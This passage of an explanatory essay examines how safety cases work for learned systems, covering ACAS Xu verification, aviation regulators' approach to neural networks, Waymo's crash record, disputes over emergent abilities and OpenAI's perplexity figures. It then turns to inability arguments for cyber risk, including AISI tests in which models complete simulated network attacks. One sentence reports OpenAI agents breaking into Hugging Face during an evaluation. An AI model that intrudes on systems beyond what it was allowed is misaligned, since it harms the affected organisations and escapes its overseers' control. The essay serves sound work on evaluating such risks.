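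In one network, Reluplex found an encounter where the advice disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown signs of the problem, and the developers planned to retrain the network. In another case, 35 networks violated a property requiring that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option for a distant intruder. The engineers decided that this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The mistake was in the property, and a proof doesn't protect against a badly written requirement.

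The proofs have other limits. The program used rounded arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues could not strictly guarantee its results. They proved properties of the networks' advice, but left for later work whether an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid a collision. They could show that small changes to one particular encounter would not alter the advice, but could prove a similar property for all inputs at once only on small networks.

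Newer programs can handle networks with many thousands of nodes, but they mostly prove that small changes to a particular input leave the output the same. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), which adapts the method to convolutional networks, which often process images, still cites ACAS Xu as evidence that such proofs could work on real networks. Each ACAS Xu network has only about 13,000 adjustable parameters. To prove much about a larger system, engineers must deal with its size and also state the property they want to prove in terms of the network's inputs. They can easily express "the intruder is directly ahead" as ranges of angle and distance, but they can't express "there is a pedestrian in the picture" as ranges of pixel values.

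### What aviation regulators will accept

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the FAA are both starting with fixed networks. The FAA's 2024 roadmap on AI distinguishes "learned" systems, which engineers freeze after training, from "learning" systems, which keep adapting in service. The FAA's first approvals will cover only learned systems. EASA has likewise begun with networks that engineers train beforehand on labelled examples. Both start there because a test report describes the network as it was when tested, and may no longer be accurate if the network changes.

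The agencies differ on what to do next. EASA is writing general standards first. Its central idea is "learning assurance", which extends the usual checks on software development to the data and the training. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, a manufacturer's engineers must define the operating domain, show that the data covers it, and test the network on data not used in training. They must also quantify how much worse the network might perform on new inputs. Where nobody can fully explain how the network produces its answers, EASA expects additional safeguards.

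For EASA (2026), assurance means evidence that a system performs its function safely and reliably "within its declared operational domain". Engineers use the declared domain to decide what data to collect, and without it nobody could say whether the training data had a gap. The crew use it to know when not to rely on the system, and it gives the regulator something definite to check.

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025 and presents them as aviation's response to the European Union's AI Act. They cover systems that assist people or cooperate with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that public comments had closed in March and that the agency had yet to publish its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released draft guidance on reinforcement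 learning and on advanced automation, where the person responsible may be elsewhere or not involved at all during the operation.

The FAA prefers to learn from individual projects. Its main example is a small network from the manufacturer Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The pilot can ignore the recommendation, so the function falls into level D, the lowest level for functions whose failure would affect safety. Collins documented the network's design, operating domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how that evidence could satisfy its existing rules. The FAA made no concessions for the network being only one component of a larger system.

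A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, has worked since 2019 on a standard that both regulators could accept. It is called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September of that year. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a target date of June 2026, while a EUROCAE list of planned documents gave the end of 2026.

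The first edition will cover only levels C and D, where a failure can be no worse than "major". The committee could not agree on guidance for levels A and B, and EASA won't initially accept networks at those levels. As a side effect, the restriction keeps the required failure rates high enough to verify by testing, as the British limit on claims for reactor software does.

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA has reservations about the draft standard because it concentrates on how engineers develop a network. The FAA wants measurements of the finished network, such as its expected error and how far its output shifts when an input changes slightly. Critics of the standards for ordinary airliner software made much the same complaint. Engineers can at least take such measurements when a network has a fixed job, because they can run it on millions of examples and count the errors.

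### A safety case for a driverless taxi

Cars had no equivalent of aviation's detailed certification for software, and developers of driverless cars have relied more on safety cases. UL 4600, which the American standards organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in April 2020, explicitly requires one. It has long lists of hazards and common oversights that the developer's argument must address, and it requires an independent assessment, but it doesn't prescribe a design or a crash rate. Developers must also choose safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show whether an assumption in the safety case has stopped being true. For example, if the safety case depends on the car detecting cyclists at a certain distance, the developer must keep measuring that distance on the road.

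The United Nations forum that sets vehicle rules for many countries began regulating automated driving with a narrow operating domain. Its Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, originally covered cars that keep themselves in lane at up to 60 kilometres per hour, on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists and with a barrier between opposing traffic. UN experts have since developed a broader method for assessing automated driving. It combines an audit of the manufacturer with simulation, tests on tracks and public roads, and monitoring once the cars are in use.

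Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has published its approach to safety cases in some detail. The top claim is that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The company breaks this down into three layers (the vehicle and its equipment, how it drives, and how the service is run) and sets acceptance criteria for the hazards in each. According to *Expanding the Classical V-Model for the Development of Complex Systems Incorporating AI* (2025), Waymo also assesses the case's credibility by asking whether the evidence supports the claims, and it keeps revising the case as experience accumulates.

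A developer can also restrict the operating domain, for example by keeping its cars off snowy roads until it has evidence of how they perform in snow. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), the company commits to making a new readiness decision before it enters new environments or operating conditions. After launch, staff monitor whether the cars meet the targets on which the approval depended.

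A safety case approach does not guarantee a good result, and driverless cars from companies other than Waymo have been involved in serious accidents. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) mentions an Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, and Cruise, the General Motors subsidiary whose driverless taxis stopped operating in San Francisco in 2023 after several pedestrians were injured.

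### Waymo's crash record

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. American drivers then had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the same arithmetic as for aircraft, a driverless fleet would have to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

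A real fleet will probably have some fatal crashes, which increases the distance it must drive. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet would need about 8.8 billion miles, enough to observe roughly 96 deaths, to estimate its death rate to within 20%. They concluded that test driving alone could not demonstrate the cars' safety before they went on sale. The death rate for human drivers is still an easier target than aviation's. At 25 miles per hour, it is about one death in 3.7 million hours, some 270 times the rate that regulators allow for a single catastrophic failure condition in an airliner.

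By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. It compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

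The last row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Even allowing for luck, we can be 95% confident that Waymo's true average for that distance was below about nine.

The comparison depends on several choices. It leaves out motorways, where Waymo has driven relatively little, and none of the cities has much snow. Waymo adjusts the human figures for the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but not for the time of day. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because an estimated 32% of them go unreported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would be about three-quarters instead of 82%. The human drivers include people who were drunk or looking at their phones, so the reduction would be smaller if Waymo were compared only with sober, attentive drivers.

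The benefit also varies with the type of crash. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Waymo did the analysis itself, though it used federally required crash reports, published the data, and took its methods from peer-reviewed papers.

The evidence on deaths is still weak. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to detect a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, so it doesn't report them separately. Its total mileage is now close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure assumes no deaths and a system that stays the same throughout. Quartz (2026) reported that analysts had similar reservations about an earlier version of the data, including that the cars use only urban roads mapped in advance.

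### Carrying evidence across software updates

Waymo's 271.3 million miles span many software versions and several hardware versions. If each update reset the count to zero, no version would be in use long enough to provide much evidence of its safety. A fleet covering five million miles a week would need more than a year without an update or a death to reach 275 million miles.

Waymo tests each new version against the acceptance criteria in its safety case before releasing it. After release, the crash record shows whether the versions that passed were safe. That record is mainly evidence about the approval process, and it supports the safety of the next version only if that version goes through the same process and does not differ too much from its predecessors.

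Simulation provides evidence about crashes that are too rare to wait for. In one study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. Engineers can repeat a test like this for every new version. However, the results are only as reliable as the simulation, and the test can't include kinds of crash that only a driverless car would cause.

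A fleet's overall crash rate can hide the effect of a software update that makes the cars less safe. Waymo has had roughly 183 crashes with a reported injury. If a new version doubled the injury rate for ten million miles, it would add about seven, and the overall rate would rise only from 0.67 to 0.70 per million miles. Tests before release and monitoring of recent performance therefore matter more for a new version than the total does. Aviation regulators are stricter about changes. Under EASA's guidance, engineers must work out which parts of the evidence to renew even when they move an unchanged network to a different onboard computer.

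### What a general-purpose model lacks

ACAS Xu and Waymo show that a learned system can support a serious safety argument even though nobody can read its code. The difficulty OpenAI describes therefore can't come from the use of neural networks alone.

The most obvious difference between these networks and frontier models is that these networks have a narrow task. An ACAS Xu network turns five numbers into five scores, and engineers could compare its advice with a table that already gave the answers. A frontier model may draft a contract and look for flaws in a web server, and no such table exists for either task. A property such as "never helps an attacker" cannot be expressed as ranges of input, which is also a problem for proposals to give general AI formal guarantees.

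The operating domain is also harder to define. Waymo decides which streets its cars use, whereas the users of a general-purpose model can type almost anything. Habli and colleagues observe that safety cases for frontier models examine dangerous capabilities in isolation from any specific deployment. They would rather build these arguments into a safety case for the whole system that uses the model. A hospital could follow this advice when it uses a model to summarise patients' notes, because it knows its staff, its patients and what an error could do. The advice helps a developer much less in deciding whether to release the model to the public.

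Testers can measure how often a general-purpose model fails in some ways, such as writing a faulty program or inventing a reference. But unlike a car or plane crash, a flaw that a model leaves in a program may go unnoticed for years. For the most serious harms, such as an attack on a power grid, there may be no past cases to count.

People already tolerate the rate at which human drivers crash, so it can serve as a benchmark for driverless cars. An AI model's error rate on ordinary work can likewise be compared with a professional's. But there is no such benchmark for the chance that a model will help someone build a weapon, so a developer has to choose a threshold, as Buhl and colleagues did in their sample case, and persuade others that it is reasonable.

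Frontier models resemble the aircraft networks in that they are usually learned rather than learning systems. Developers usually fix a model's parameters before release, so its test results describe the model that people will use. But they replace that model within months. When Waymo replaces a version of its software, the new one still drives a car through the same streets, so much of the old evidence still applies. How much evidence carries over from one frontier model to the next depends on how much their capabilities differ.

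## Whether AI capabilities really arrive in jumps

If AI capabilities grew slowly and predictably, a developer could keep most of last year's evidence and allow a margin for the difference. Researchers have disputed since 2022 whether they do. The dispute is confusing partly because people use the word "jump" for three different things:

- A sharp rise on one test: smaller models do no better than chance, and above a certain size the scores climb steeply.
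- A large gain between releases: a company's new model does much better than the one it replaces.
- An unforeseen ability: a model turns out to be able to do something that nobody predicted.

Each can happen without the others. A company that releases a model every two years will show large gains between releases even if progress is steady. Researchers might correctly forecast a sharp rise. And an ability could improve gradually for years while nobody tests for it.

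An unforeseen ability weakens a safety case most, because nobody tests for a hazard that isn't on the developer's list. After a large gain between releases, the developer can at least measure it and write a new case. A sharp rise on one test mainly makes forecasts less reliable, since a low score this year no longer implies a low score next year.

Most research on emergence has nevertheless focused on sharp rises in ability. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cites a review of around 100 papers, most of which equate emergence with abilities appearing discontinuously as models or their training data grow.

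### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extending the trend in the smaller models' scores would not predict it. They collected published results for several model families and noted the model size at which each ability first appeared.

| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training operations |
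|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Answering questions designed to elicit common falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Telling whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> |

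These figures are coarse because each model family has only a few sizes. The larger of the two GPT-3 models in the table used 13 times as much computing as the smaller, so the longer sums could have become possible anywhere in between.

The last row shows why it is risky to argue that a model is incapable of something, even when experts have a plausible explanation for the inability. GPT-3's developers found that even their largest model did no better than chance on the word-meaning test when given one example. They suggested that the network's design or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size that could read text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM without any such change, using about eight times as much computing as GPT-3, and it beat chance.

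Better training can also give a smaller model an ability that larger models lack. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter version of Google's PaLM beat chance, while GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA, both more than twice its size, did not. They thought better training data might be part of the reason. A developer therefore can't safely assume that a model below a given size or amount of computing will lack an ability.

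### The objection from scoring

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many sharp rises come from the way researchers score the answers. Take a model that adds four-digit numbers and gets credit only if every digit of the answer is right. If it gets each digit right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets an answer of L digits right with probability

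p<sup>L</sup>

As p improves smoothly, p<sup>L</sup> stays close to zero for a long time and then rises steeply.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how answers are scored. It used four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When scored by the number of wrong digits instead of wrong answers, the models improved steadily with size. Even the smallest model beat chance under the all-or-nothing score once the test had many more questions, enough to catch its rare successes.

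Schaeffer and colleagues also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests that had supplied many of the reported cases. Claimed emergent abilities appeared under only four of its 39 preferred scoring methods, and two all-or-nothing methods accounted for more than 92% of the cases. LaMDA's sharp rises on multiple-choice tests disappeared when they scored the probability it gave to each option. Finally, they deliberately created an "emergent" ability in networks that classify images. The networks' accuracy rose smoothly with size, but it appeared to jump when a network got credit only for classifying several images in a row correctly.

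Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that some reported emergent abilities looked like products of the analysis, not that language models can't have such abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists several tasks, including modular arithmetic and questions about the periodic table, on which scores still rise sharply when partial credit is given. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

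### A task with 20 steps

Partial-credit scores are useful for forecasting, but harm often depends on finishing the task. An intruder who completes 19 of the 20 steps needed to steal a database has not stolen it, so for such a task the all-or-nothing score is the one that measures the danger.

The formula above gives the chance that a model completes all 20 steps, if its errors are independent and it can't go back and correct them.

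| Success at each step | Average number of steps right | Success at the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | 1% |
| 90% | 18 | 12% |
| 95% | 19 | 36% |
| 99% | 19.8 | 82% |

The last column rises much less gradually than the middle one. This is easy to explain from the per-step rate after the fact. But to predict the danger from the smooth curve, an assessor must know which per-step rate makes the task dangerous, and that depends on how many steps the task has.

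Suppose today's model succeeds at 90% of steps and the trend points to 97% for its successor. On a task with five steps, the success rate for the whole task would rise from 59% to 86%, so today's model would already be dangerous. On a task with 20 steps, it would rise from 12% to 54%. On a task with 100 steps, it would rise from 0.003% to about 5%, and the assessor might reasonably worry more about the model after next. If the attack has never been carried out, nobody knows which of these cases applies.

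Steps also differ in difficulty. If a model succeeds 99% of the time at each of 19 steps but always fails at the 20th, it never completes the task. If its successor also manages that step 90% of the time, it completes the task 74% of the time. Changing the scoring would not remove this jump, because the model's chance of completing the harmful task really has risen that much. Partial credit would have shown that the first model could do almost every step, but not how soon a later model would manage the remaining one.

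Even the 1% in the first row may be too high. An attacker who can make 100 independent attempts at that rate has about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once. Testers who make 50 attempts will more often than not see no success. They would need about 260 attempts without a success to conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate is lower, by the same arithmetic that engineers use for rare failures.

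A model that corrects its own mistakes will do better than the formula predicts. Partial credit is easy to award for addition, where every digit has a right answer, but much harder for a task that could be done in many ways, because testers have to decide beforehand what the steps are.

### Forecasts based on training loss

Developers can forecast a model's loss quite well. The loss is the model's average error in predicting the next piece of text, and it falls smoothly as computing power increases. If each ability appeared at a known loss, developers could predict abilities too.

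In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. The models had between 300 million and 32 billion parameters. They gave each model 12 tests. A small model trained for a long time and a large model trained for a short time scored about the same if their losses were the same.

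On eight of the tests, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and maths problems in the two languages, every model scored no better than guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2, after which scores began to climb.

Du and colleagues also checked whether all-or-nothing scoring had created this threshold. The threshold remained when they measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option on the exam questions. They also used the Brier score, another continuous measure, which penalises misplaced confidence and is better when lower. It improved before the threshold, which seems to favour Schaeffer and colleagues, but this early improvement only brought the models closer to the score for guessing. Giving each of four options a probability of 25% scores 0.75, and no model beat that before its loss reached 2.2.

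A loss of 2.2 can't serve as a general warning line, because loss depends on the text used and on how the software splits it into pieces. Du and colleagues therefore caution against comparing losses between models trained on different text. They also could not say whether more thresholds lie ahead.

Smaller experiments support the same conclusion. In *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall* (2025), models of different sizes learned to continue a recalled sequence when their loss fell to slightly above 0.1, but learned to resume one only at about 0.065. In one setting, the smallest model learned to resume a sequence at a loss about 0.02 higher than the others. Although the two skills are closely related, they appeared at different losses, which the researchers found by training the models and observing when each skill emerged. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based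 Language Models* (2025) also reports abrupt changes in models far smaller than commercial ones, so such changes apparently don't require a large model.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, tested a way to forecast an ability before any model has it. They took small models that were still guessing at a task and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on examples of the task. Fine-tuned models begin to succeed at a smaller scale than others. By varying the number of examples, the researchers could fit a curve that predicts the scale at which models without fine-tuning will begin to succeed. They tried the method on four standard language tests where larger models were already known to succeed. In some cases they accurately predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computing would have the ability.

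This method is a real advance for hazards that someone has already listed, but it starts from a chosen task, so it can't reveal an ability that nobody has thought of. Its predictions would not have extended far enough for GPT-3's developers to foresee PaLM's result on the word-meaning test, since PaLM used eight times as much computing as GPT-3. To apply the method to a dangerous task, a developer must also collect examples of the task and train models to do it.

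### A steady index and a sudden test result

AI systems were passing tests sooner than expected well before 2026. Karnofsky (2025), in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*, gives the example of Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. In a 2016 competition the best programs barely beat chance. By 2019 programs had reached 90%, though critics suspected they did so partly by exploiting quirks in the questions. That year researchers wrote a harder set, on which the best programs scored between 59% and 74% and people scored 94%. In 2022 a language model scored 96% on it. Karnofsky acknowledges such problems with benchmarks but concludes that AI no longer has stable, well-understood limitations, which an inability argument depends on.

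Gains between releases are harder to compare over long periods because developers keep replacing tests that have become too easy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found dramatic improvements both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but each set of improvements was on the tests that people cared about at the time.

Epoch's Capabilities Index is meant to avoid this problem by combining many tests into one scale. The best score rose from 136.6 for OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025, or about 15 points a year. Epoch put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, a rise of about 16 points a year since GPT-5. Epoch estimates the trend since September 2024 at 14 points a year. Successive record holders up to late 2025 added between 0.3 and 6 points, but no release departed from the trend.

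The pace did increase at one point, when developers learned to train models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI finds that models without this training improved by only about 6 points a year. An assessor who had extended that older trend would have badly underestimated the progress that followed.

By contrast, scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to over 60% in less than six months. This test puts a model in unfamiliar puzzle environments where it has to work out the rules by acting, and people can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, recorded a best score of 0.50% for the models available at its launch in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported a score of 62.7% on 3 September. The same standard software connected each model to the test.

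Part of this contrast comes from how the two measures work. A single test has a floor and a ceiling, and scores change most while models pass through the range of difficulty it covers. The index averages over many tests, some nearly solved and others barely begun, so its curve is smoother. Its points also come from a statistical model, and they may not all represent the same amount of ability.

However, the scoring argument doesn't explain away the ARC-AGI-3 result. If the test were a 20-step task, a rise from 0.50% to 62.7% would mean that success at each step had gone from about 77% to 98%, a tenfold fall in errors. The real test isn't built that way, so the calculation is only an illustration, but a tenfold fall in errors within six months would be a large gain on any scale.

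On the same day, GPT-6 Astra also scored 99.9% with different connecting software, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's working memory. Elicitation is the effort to get a model to show the most it can do, through prompting, tools or further training. Here, a change in elicitation raised the score by 37 percentage points without any change to the model. A safety case that relied on the standard result would have understated what the model could already do.

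### OpenAI's perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that included data AI companies normally keep secret. He wanted to persuade other developers to agree on limits tied to a measure called perplexity. The data are also relevant to whether anyone can predict what a new model will do.

Log-perplexity is another name for the loss. To calculate it, developers give the model text that it did not see in training and note the probability p that it assigns to each piece that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p. A score of 0.99 therefore corresponds to a typical probability of e<sup>−0.99</sup>, or 37%. (The typical value here is a geometric mean, and the calculation assumes that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.)

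| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right next piece | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5: fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4: useful reasoning in writing before it answers |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | New abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking answers to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.7 | About 50% | Further major abilities, as yet unknown |

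The middle column rises only from 37% to 47% between the model behind the original ChatGPT and a model that produced new mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. Pachocki writes that the important results started coming, one after another, once the company upgraded to the model at 0.76.

Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known in advance that these abilities would appear at these scores. He expects more to appear at 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be and says that OpenAI "may not be testing for them today". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longstanding critic of AI development, commented that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which score. A company with years of private data on its own models can apparently forecast that new abilities will appear, but not which hazards to list.

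### Doubts about the measure

Perplexity doesn't measure much of what makes recent models capable. Pachocki acknowledges that reasoning in writing greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its perplexity. Mowshowitz notes in thezvi that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Most of Epoch's rise from 136.6 to 150 happened in that period. Large gains in capability can therefore come almost entirely from later training.

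A change in measurement may also explain part of the flat stretch. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the software that splits text into pieces. If the new pieces are longer on average, the model makes fewer but harder predictions, so its average error can rise even if it understands the text just as well. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph does not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it, but adds that OpenAI admits having little held-out data.

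That data is also unusual because it is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The Free Press Journal reports that Pachocki conceded predicting code is a poor guide to the general ability of older models such as GPT-2 and GPT-3. PYMNTS reports a more basic objection from researchers at Google DeepMind, that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate.

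Comparing companies is difficult because they use different training text, test text and tokenisers. Microsoft could publish a comparable figure for its MAI-2 Base model because OpenAI had given it access to the test data and the two companies use the same tokeniser. The figure was 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called that access a special case. He suggested measuring the error per byte of text instead, which would remove the effect of the tokeniser, though companies would still need to agree on the text.

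The link between particular scores and particular abilities is weak evidence too. Pachocki drew the connections afterwards, from a handful of models, and everything about those models was improving at once. Mowshowitz accepts his account of the mathematics but doubts it shows that lower perplexity causes the abilities. No one knows the lowest possible score either, because some of what comes next in any text is unpredictable. Pachocki expects smaller improvements in the score to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach this floor, which would mean that the score curve looks flattest when abilities are growing fastest.

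### How much the argument from jumps needs

OpenAI's argument that safety cases are difficult doesn't depend on capabilities arriving in jumps. Even if every ability in this record had grown smoothly, developers still would not have known which ones to test for. The word-meaning result in 2022 and Pachocki's admission in 2026 both support that claim. The work of Schaeffer and colleagues doesn't contradict it, because they showed that researchers can often draw a smoother curve for a task they have already chosen.

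The evidence is more mixed on whether old tests can support claims about a new model. Overall progress has been steady enough for a developer to plan on about 14 to 16 index points a year. But a margin based on that average could fail for a particular skill, as ARC-AGI-3 shows, and the average rate could change again. Even steady AI progress is also faster than the slow change that aircraft engineers rely on.

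Developers can still get some warning about hazards they have listed. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, scores climbed gradually once a model had passed the threshold, which the researchers could see because they saved and tested copies of each larger model at regular intervals during training. A developer who does the same, gives partial credit and runs each test enough times to catch rare successes has a fair chance of seeing a dangerous ability while it is still unreliable. A break-in to a computer network suits this kind of testing because testers can list the steps beforehand and count how many the model completes.

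## Arguing that a model is too weak to do harm: the cyber case

If a developer can show that a model could not help anyone break into a computer network under any conditions, it does not also have to show that the model refuses harmful requests or that anyone monitors its use. In 2024 developers mostly relied on this inability argument, often without spelling it out. During 2026 the argument stopped being true of the strongest models for cyberattacks.

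### A template for the argument

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) set out the argument for a hypothetical model in *Safety case template for frontier AI*. They did not attach a number to "unacceptable" risk because they thought nobody could yet evaluate such a number reliably for frontier AI. A shortened version of their template follows.

- Claim: releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
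  - Claim: the model does not make attackers more capable at known kinds of attack, even without safeguards.
    - Claim: it cannot raise a technical non-expert to the level of a security apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical national infrastructure.
      - Claim: it scores below set thresholds on two suites of test tasks.
        - Evidence: the test results; an independent review of how the testers obtained them.
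  - Claim: the model poses no risk of new kinds of attack.
    - Evidence: monitoring after release; a procedure for revising the safety case; a procedure for taking the model offline.

The third level is a risk model, which combines an attacker, a type of attack and a target. The non-expert attacker is someone like a data analyst, with up to $1,000 and several weeks to spend. The apprentice has one to three years of professional experience.

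A developer can't test every combination, so Goemans and colleagues propose testing the easiest ones, reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This inference is less reliable for AI models than for people. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, but easily complete others that people find hard.

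Testers can't let a model attack a real power station, so they use proxy tasks, which are safe to run and should predict performance in real attacks. The template uses capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden string of characters. These are easy to mark, but the developer still has to show what a score means. To do so, it needs to know how well non-experts and apprentices do without the model, but volunteers in a study may lack a real attacker's motives. Testers under pressure to release the model might also favour exercises that it does badly on, so outsiders should check which exercises are used.

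This branch assumes that a model's results on the exercises reflect its ability to do real harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that capture-the-flag exercises test isolated skills but not the planning and adaptation a real campaign requires. Simulated networks are more realistic, but OpenAI's have no defenders to detect and interrupt an attack.

An unrealistically easy test can support an inability argument if the model fails it. A model that can't take over an undefended network is unlikely to take over a defended one. Once the model passes, the test no longer supports the argument, but it doesn't show that the model could harm a real organisation either. The developer then has no good evidence either way until someone builds a harder test.

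### A claim with no argument under it

The branch on new kinds of attack has a different fault. Feakins and colleagues point out that the template cites evidence for the claim in this branch but gives no argument for why the evidence supports it.

The missing argument would have to assume that monitoring would pick up the new attack, and that staff would recognise it and withdraw the model before it did serious harm. Goemans and colleagues themselves warned that harm might come faster than anyone could respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to withdraw a product. If anyone can download the model, the developer can't withdraw it.

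Even a complete argument of this kind would show only that the developer could limit the damage, not that the model is unable to carry out a new kind of attack. Part of the inability case therefore depends on safeguards.

The template's list of attackers also runs from novices to well-resourced states and leaves out the model itself. Goemans and colleagues described autonomous attacks by AI systems as speculative and left them for later research. Less than two years later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation.

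### No successes in ten attempts

AISI built a simulated company network, The Last Ones, to test whether a model can carry out an attack from beginning to end. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates it would take a person 20 hours. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps over ten attempts and never finished.

Suppose a developer had used that result in an inability argument. If the model's true chance of finishing is r, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − r)<sup>10</sup>. Setting this equal to 0.05, as in the calculation for aircraft, gives

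r = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/10</sup> ≈ 0.26

If a model fails all ten attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, an attacker who ran the model ten times would have a 95% chance of at least one success. Thirty failures in a row would lower the upper limit to about 10%, and about 300 would lower it to 1%.

The step count is no more reassuring. Suppose, for illustration, that the model has the same chance p of getting past every step, and that an attempt ends at the first failure. The average number of completed steps is then

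p + p<sup>2</sup> + … + p<sup>32</sup>

An average of 16 corresponds to a p of about 95%, and a model with that p would finish the whole attack about 22% of the time. It would fail all ten attempts about 9% of the time. But if one particular step was beyond Opus 4.6, its true success rate on the whole attack was zero. Ten failures aren't enough to tell which of these is true.

In April 2026 AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had finished in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. In the simplified calculation, a model only has to halve its error rate per step to go from 16 steps to 22. The three successes alone are weak evidence, since two equally good models would split three successes this way about one time in ten. But Mythos Preview also got further on average, and it solved 73% of expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

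AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Capability jumped between two versions of the same model, so a safety case for the earlier version would not have covered the later one.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that such abilities are increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer can't keep an inability argument valid just by not training its models to hack.

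These networks had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who think Anthropic exaggerated the danger. They may be right, but their doubts wouldn't be enough to support an inability argument, because the developer has to show that the model can't do harm.

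### From below High to Critical in under nine months

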